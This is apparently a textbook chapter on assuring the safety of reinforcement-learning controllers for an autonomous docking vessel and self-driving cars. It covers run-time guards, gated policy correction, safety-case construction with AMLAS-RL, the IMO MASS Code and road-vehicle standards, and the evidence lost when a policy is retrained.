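Braking to a stop is not always the safe command for a car in traffic. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, describe a simulated car that slows for a red light while another vehicle pulls out from the side. The original driving network kept braking and the vehicles collided. With their method, the car sped up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s during three short interventions and passed with 0.53 m to spare. When they removed either of the first two interventions,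 the car crashed. An assessor would also want to know whether the car crossed the stop line on red.

The method leaves the original network unchanged and adds a second one, trained with PPO, that corrects its output only while a gate is open. Two more networks control the gate. One estimates whether the original policy would stay safe from the present state, and the other estimates whether the car can still get back to a state from which it would. The gate opens when the first estimate drops below 0.3 and the second is at least 0.1, and closes when the first rises above 0.9. The gap between the two thresholds for the first estimate keeps the gate from opening and closing rapidly. It also addresses a weakness in many guards, which may hand control back in a state that the policy still can't handle.

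Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs. For comparison, they retrained the whole original network with reinforcement learning on the same unsafe scenarios.

| | Original policy | With the gated correction | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in the 244 scenarios that the original failed | 244 | 127 | 133 |
| Unsafe in the 1,464 scenarios that the original passed | 0 | 13 | 593 |
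| Total unsafe | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The correction repaired 48% of the failures but caused 13 new ones, so the total fell by 43%. Retraining the whole network repaired almost as many but caused far more new failures, which is a strong argument for leaving a working policy alone and intervening only where it fails.

The paper's safety guarantee assumes that the car's next state follows exactly from its present one, and that the two estimates are correct. With perfect estimates, the gate would never open in a scenario that the original policy handles safely, but it opened in about 85 of them. It also stayed closed in about 42 of the scenarios that the original policy failed. The method is useful for reducing accidents, but it doesn't provide the assurance that Simplex was designed to provide, because opaque networks decide when to intervene and what to do.

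### What a guard depends on

A simple, reviewable guard can still fail if its measurements are wrong. If the position reading freezes at 10 m, the stopping-distance rule keeps allowing 0.95 m/s until the vessel hits the quay. If the policy and the guard use the same satellite receiver, one fault can give both the wrong position, and the calculation of one contact in 100,000 dockings no longer holds. A laser or radar rangefinder that only the guard uses would remove that shared weakness.

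The guard also needs an accurate model of the machine. If wind halves the vessel's braking to 0.025 m/s², a guard that still assumes normal braking and acts at 3 m will brake too late, and the vessel will strike the quay at about 0.35 m/s. Larger margins protect against this but cause more interventions. A guard that brakes on every second approach slows the vessel down and gives the crew a reason to switch it off. In one variant tested in *Learning When to Act*, the guard overrode the policy on 80.6% of steps, so the backup was in control most of the time and there was little reason to train a policy.

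The backup must bring the machine to a safe state. A vessel that has stopped 3 m from the quay will drift if its thrusters go idle in a crosswind, and a car that stops in a motorway lane is a hazard to others. The engineer therefore has to specify a *fallback state* for each situation, such as holding position in open water or stopping on the hard shoulder. Rules for autonomous ships and vehicles may also require one.

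All these calculations hold only within the machine's *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. For the docking vessel, the domain might include wind up to 10 m/s, a working satellite position and no ice. The guard has to detect when the vessel leaves this domain, but some of the conditions have no dedicated sensor. A fouled propeller, for instance, goes undetected until the vessel tries to brake.

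One remedy is to compare the machine's response with the guard's model before relying on the model. In open water, the vessel could apply full reverse thrust for ten seconds. With the model's 1-second delay and braking of 0.05 m/s², it should lose 0.45 m/s. If it loses only 0.27 m/s, its real braking is 0.03 m/s², and it needs 4.7 m to stop from 0.5 m/s instead of 3 m. The guard can then use the longer distance, or keep the vessel outside the harbour until somebody finds the cause.

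## Making the safety case for a ship or a vehicle

Tests, proofs and a run-time guard each support part of the judgement that a controller is safe enough to use. Engineers use a *safety case* to show an assessor how these parts fit together and what they leave out. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation.

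### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the guard stops the vessel in time". *Evidence* is a test result, proof or record that is relevant to the claim, and the *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough. An *assumption* is a statement that the argument relies on without proof.

Take the claim that the docking vessel, with its guard switched on, hits the quay in fewer than 1 in 100,000 dockings. Testing this directly would take about 300,000 dockings without a contact. An argument can split the claim in two:

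- the policy gets into a dangerous situation in fewer than 1 in 1,000 dockings;
- the guard fails to prevent contact in fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous situations.

By the 3/n rule, 3,000 dockings without a dangerous situation support the first claim, and 300 dangerous situations without a contact support the second. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 100,000, so 3,300 runs do the work of 300,000. (Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.)

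The saving depends on the assumption that the guard works as well in the dangerous situations the policy creates as in the 300 the engineer tested. Suppose the position reading freezes in 1 docking in 10,000, which both misleads the policy and keeps the guard from detecting the danger. The vessel would then hit the quay at least ten times as often as the claim allows. Further tests with working sensors would never reveal the problem, but a reviewer of the argument can spot the assumption and ask for a separate rangefinder.

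Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that links each claim to its sub-claims, evidence and context. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) includes one for SimLingo, a driving system that follows instructions in ordinary language. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The context attached to this claim is a driving simulator in which other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Without that context, a reader could think the claim covered real streets.

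In a conventional safety case, much of the argument traces each requirement to the code that implements it, but a trained policy has no such code. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) say that safety cases for reinforcement learning components are challenging to construct, and propose a framework that they demonstrate on three small-drone applications.

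### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

AMLAS is a method for building a safety case while a team develops a machine learning component. Its designers intended it for supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL, and demonstrates the new version on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones.

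1. **Scoping.** The team describes the vehicle and its surroundings and sets the safety requirements. The vehicle must reach the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.
2. **Requirements for the learned component.** The policy controls the whole vehicle, so the requirements carry over unchanged. If it controlled only the steering, the team would have to work out what the steering must do for the vehicle to meet them.
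3. **Data management.** A simulator takes the place of a data set, and the team has to justify that it is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The team also writes plans for training and internal testing. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.
4. **Learning.** The developers design the reward, train one or more policies, record their choices and run the internal tests.
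5. **Verification.** The separate team carries out its plan.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the policy inside the complete system and log its errors. The log has to cover sequences of states, because one state seldom shows what went wrong.

Each stage produces a piece of the written argument, and the team returns to an earlier stage after a failure. Keeping the verification plan secret prevents developers from tuning the policy to pass it, as they can with a fixed scenario library. Imrie and colleagues trained their policy with DDPG, an off-policy method related to TD3. None of the stages depends on DDPG, so a team using PPO could follow them too.

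| | Requirement | Developers, 1,000 trials | Verifiers, 500 random trials | Verifiers, 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle breaks two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and recommend returning to stage 3. The vehicle therefore never reached stage 6. This demonstrates the method well, because the second team found a weakness in a policy that the developers had passed.

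The results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. A vehicle with a true success rate of 60% would have 144 or fewer successes in 250 trials about one time in four, so the failure on the first requirement may be due to chance. The pass may also be due to chance, since a vehicle with a true rate of 59% would reach the developers' 602 successes in 1,000 trials about 23% of the time.

The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the team reported an average. If four missions in five spent 5 steps in the zones and the fifth spent 60, the average would be 16, yet one mission in five would break the limit. The team should have counted the missions that exceeded it. The evidence on collisions is better, since 27 collisions in 500 random trials put the upper bound on the collision rate below 8%.

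The verifiers also built a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's journey from 5,000 further trials and analysed it with a program called a model checker, which gave a success rate of 60.4% and a collision rate of 5.8%. The agreement with the test results is reassuring, but the model came from the same simulator as the tests. It estimates how often the vehicle fails but, unlike a proof about the network, does not show that any kind of failure is impossible.

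An assessor would also question three details in the written record. The printed reward subtracts a negative penalty, so a collision earns the vehicle a bonus of 10. The printed formulas for the model checker swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so taken literally they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported collision rate of 7.56% in 1,000 trials would mean 75.6 collisions. The first two are probably mistakes in the write-up, like the sign error in the docking vessel's reward, but a safety case should point to the code and the raw counts so that the assessor doesn't have to guess.

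### A safety case written afterwards

Imrie and colleagues compare their method with a 2024 safety case for a reinforcement learning component on the Quanser QCar, a small physical vehicle. The component was already finished, so the Quanser researchers applied only three AMLAS stages: scoping, requirements and deployment. They first listed ways the car could malfunction in each driving situation, then rated each hazard by how severe it was, how often it could arise and how easily someone could control it.

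The Quanser case covers a physical car, unlike the AMLAS-RL case, whose vehicle exists only in a simulator. But its researchers left out the stages on data, learning and verification, so the argument can't show why the training was adequate, and no separate team prepared tests that the developers had not seen. They also proposed a final phase to trace how later changes to the algorithm or the car would affect the safety case, but did not carry it out.

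Rørvik trained the docking policy before anyone planned a safety case, so it is in the same position as the Quanser component. The published account of the training is incomplete. Because training in simulation is quick, retraining a policy under all six stages would probably be easier than reconstructing the missing history.

### The MASS Code

Anyone making a safety case for an autonomous ship can now work from an international code. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, adopted the MASS Code, a safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships. The IMO invites governments to apply the code from 1 July 2026, but it is not mandatory, and its provisions use "should" throughout (IMO, 2026).

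The code covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the convention on safety at sea, mostly those of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages. Governments may apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. It would apply to a small vessel that stays in Norwegian waters only if Norway chose to apply it. The code also covers single functions on ships with a crew. Equipment counts as autonomous if its makers designed and verified it to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions, and an automatic docking system fits this definition.

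The applicant works with the *Administration*, the authority of the state whose flag the ship flies, through preliminary design, approval of that design, testing and simulation, final approval, and operation. Both sides work from a *concept of operations*, a document that describes the ship and how it will operate. The ship must be as safe as a conventional ship is expected to be, but the code doesn't give a figure for this. If crews on similar ships hit the quay hard once in 20,000 dockings (an invented figure), the applicant would need about 60,000 dockings without a hard contact to show that its ship is no worse. Few ports are likely to have the records for this comparison.

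The Administration can issue a provisional certificate before full-scale tests, for a limited period and area, once it has accepted the tests of the individual systems and any simulation results. The code also calls for extra protection during the full-scale tests. This arrangement would suit practice dockings at an imaginary quay in open water, with a captain ready to take over.

**Risk assessment.** Applicants should eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the rest through independent layers of protection, in proportion to the risk. IMO asks them to consider single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, such as a fault in a satellite receiver that feeds both the policy and its guard.

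**Operational design domain.** The code distinguishes a system's operational design domain from the *operational envelope*, which describes the capabilities and limits of the whole ship. Each system's domain should include conditions such as the maximum wind speed and wave height, and the system should be able to detect whether it is inside its domain. The docking vessel would need a wind sensor and a separate program that prevents docking from starting when the wind is above the limit.

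A system may be outside its domain while the ship is still within its envelope. For example, if the wind rises above the policy's limit but the crew can still dock by hand, the ship is only in a *degraded state*.

If the ship can't stay within its envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state. The applicant should assess the risk of each fallback state and be able to test how the ship enters and leaves it. Depending on the risk, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state at any time. For example, the docking vessel could hold position outside the harbour, but if a thruster failure caused the emergency, it would need another option, such as an anchor or a tug.

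A human master should be responsible for the ship at all times and able to intervene, and may work from a remote centre if nobody is on board. The override for autonomous navigation should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls. A stop button that sends a request to the computer running the policy would not be independent. The crew should have "ample time" to understand the situation and take over. An operator with only 20 seconds before it is too late to stop the vessel would hardly have ample time, so the safety case would need timed trials with real crews, or the vessel would need to approach more slowly.

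The ship should comply with the international collision regulations, whatever its controller. The docking policy's reward did not include them, so in a busy harbour another system or the master would have to apply them. The code lets an Administration waive chapters that are irrelevant to a particular ship, but an applicant would struggle to argue that these rules are irrelevant to a vessel crossing traffic.

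### Whether a PPO policy can be "transparent and explainable"

IMO asks that software be "transparent and explainable" for as long as it is in use, and that this apply to all of its decision-making. The aim is for relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, with auditable methods, data sources and design documents.

On a strict reading, every command needs a reason that a person can follow and that produced the command. A neural network trained with PPO doesn't meet this requirement. Explaining the network with a linear model tree doesn't solve the problem, because the tree doesn't compute commands the way the network does, and the trees built so far are too unreliable at docking to replace it. A small linear policy or a model predictive controller would come much closer to meeting the requirement.

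An applicant might argue that the real decision is whether to allow a command, and that a guard with readable rules makes it. Those rules show why each command was acceptable, but not why the policy chose it over the thousands of others the guard would also have allowed.

On a looser reading, good documentation and a well-trained crew are enough. Two of the code's principles support this reading, namely that it should be technology neutral and that it should avoid unintended barriers to new technology. A strict reading would also exclude neural networks that recognise other ships in camera images, which an autonomous ship may well need. But the code covers auditing and design transparency in separate provisions, so on the looser reading the words about all decision-making add little. The looser reading is still more likely, because the sentence about personnel gives the purpose of explainability.

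The docking vessel's published record would not satisfy an auditor, because it omits settings and misprints the reward. The applicant would need the reward code, the simulator's parameters, the seeds, the software versions and all the test results, including the failures.

The logging requirement is easier to meet. The IMO asks for records of automated decision-making, kept for at least 30 days. Logged once per second, the nine inputs and five commands take up about 145 megabytes over that period. If the controller runs without exploration noise and its weights are kept, an investigator could reproduce every command, though this would not explain why the controller issued it.

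An examiner could test the crew's understanding by stopping recordings of twenty dockings at random moments, asking operators what the vessel will do next and whether they would intervene, and comparing their answers with what happened. A certificate of course attendance would be much weaker evidence.

Each Administration decides for itself whether the applicant has done enough, so two states may read the same sentence differently. A certificate lapses when the ship moves to another flag, and the new state should issue its own only when fully satisfied that the ship complies. A shipowner whose first state accepted a looser reading might then have to make the case again.

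### From voluntary code to binding rules

According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, IMO plans to use experience with its voluntary code to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The Maritime Safety Committee will next set up a working group to plan how to gather this experience. The committee is scheduled to meet from 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), so there is no outcome yet. A ship that enters service in 2027 will probably still be sailing when the mandatory code takes effect, so its owner should keep enough evidence to meet stricter wording on explainability.

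Until then, applicants can get more detailed guidance from DNV's 2023 recommended practice RP-0671, which covers the assurance of systems that contain AI. The practice starts from claims about the whole system and works down to claims and evidence about its AI components. This approach suits the docking vessel, whose safety depends on the guard, the sensors and the crew as much as on the network. Following the practice is voluntary and does not replace approval by the flag state.

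### Road vehicles

Road vehicles have more standards than ships, but most are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The main documents cover different parts of the problem.

| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | International standard, 2022 | Finding and reducing hazards that arise when every part works as designed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification, December 2024, a step short of a full standard | Safety requirements for AI components and their data, an argument that the components meet them, and monitoring in use |
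| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, first published in 2020, third edition in 2023 | A complete safety case for a vehicle that drives itself, with independent assessment |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Draft, planned for a vote in June 2026 | A safety management system, a safety case, track and road tests, and reporting once vehicles are in use |

ISO 21448 matters most for learned controllers because a PPO policy can cause an accident without any fault in the hardware or the code. The simulated car that kept braking for a red light while another vehicle pulled out from the side is a typical case. Manufacturers following the standard reduce the number of known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. For a policy, that means an adversarial search like the one that made a walking robot fall when random pushes had not.

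Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer has to justify the data. For a policy trained by self-play, the data include the behaviour of the simulated road users, which are copies of the policy, so the developer would have to show that these copies resemble human drivers closely enough.

UL 4600 does not prescribe a technology or a pass mark, so a manufacturer can use a PPO policy but must justify every threshold, such as how many simulated kilometres are enough.

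The UN regulation matters most legally, because countries that apply UN vehicle regulations can make approval depend on it. An earlier one, Regulation No. 157, covers only automated lane keeping. A manufacturer planning an approval should confirm the result of the June 2026 vote and when each country will start applying the new text. The EU AI Act applies to cars and marine equipment only indirectly. It leaves their approval to existing sector laws, and the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it updates those laws.

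### What an update does to the evidence

Retraining changes all the weights of a policy, so the safety case for the old version doesn't cover the new one. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models that an outside company can update without notice, so their owners can't freeze the system they assessed. The docking vessel's owner can, because the weights are a file of about 670 kilobytes that changes only when somebody replaces it. The vessel's computer can compare the file's checksum with the approved one before each docking. The owner couldn't freeze a policy that kept learning at sea.

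Some of the old evidence remains valid after retraining. The hazard analysis, the operational design domain and the fallback states still apply if the vessel's task stays the same. The measurements that support the simulator still apply if nobody has altered the hull or thrusters. The proof that the guard's backup can stop the vessel still holds because it doesn't depend on the policy.

Other evidence has to be produced again for the new weights. The count of clean dockings goes back to zero. A proof about the old network's output does not cover the new network, although the engineer can run the verifier again on the same property. The linear model tree describes the old policy and needs rebuilding. The guard still works, but if the new policy got into danger in 1 docking in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the bound on contacts would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

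Retraining can also break behaviour that used to be safe, as it did in Guan and Li's driving network. An applicant who wants to reuse evidence from before the retraining would have to show that this had not happened.

Crews also need time to adjust to a new policy. Operators who have watched many dockings know where the old policy usually starts to brake, and may intervene needlessly or too late if the new one starts at a different point.

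The IMO asks the operator to re-evaluate the concept of operations after hardware, software, operational or management changes. If an initial assumption or system changes in a way that alters the concept, the operator should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment, and the Administration may decide how much work that involves. The code doesn't state whether new weights in an otherwise identical program count as such a change, but they should, because they can change every command the vessel sends.

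The cost of re-approval depends mostly on tests at sea. Simulated tests take little time, but 200 real dockings after each of four updates a year would mean 800 dockings a year. The applicant could agree with the Administration beforehand which simulated tests every new version must pass, how many dockings it must then complete with a captain ready to take over, and which results would require a full new approval. It also helps to update rarely and keep the previous approved version ready to reinstall.

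### The docking vessel's safety case today

The table lists the claims an applicant could make for the docking vessel and how much evidence exists for each. Much of the evidence in the middle column comes from papers written to explain the policy, not to support its approval.

| Claim | Evidence available | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The policy docks reliably in calm conditions | Simulated dockings, including 1,000 random starts in a preliminary study | About 30,000 independent dockings with fixed weights, to show fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 |
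| The simulator behaves like the real vessel | Equations for motion in the plane, with constant damping | Coasting and thruster tests on a real vessel; wind, current and the effects of the quay wall |
| The stern thrusters never push forward when the vessel is close and too fast | None, though current verifiers could plausibly check it | The check itself, and a correction if it finds a counterexample |
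| The vessel can always stop in time, whatever the policy commands | A worked stopping-distance rule | A built and reviewed guard with its own rangefinder and measured braking |
| The vessel detects when conditions exceed its limits and enters a safe state | None | Stated limits, a wind sensor, and at least two independent fallback states tested at sea |
| The vessel obeys speed limits and collision rules | None; the reward ignored both | A speed cap in the guard, and a master or separate system that applies the rules |
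| The crew understands the vessel and can take over in time | Linear model trees that follow the policy to within about 2% on average, and an untested display | The largest error of the trees; timed trials with seafarers |
| An auditor can reconstruct how the team made the policy | Published network, reward and most PPO settings | Reward code, seeds, batch size and training log |
| An updated policy is as safe as the approved one | None | An agreed procedure for repeating the tests, and a stored copy of the approved version |
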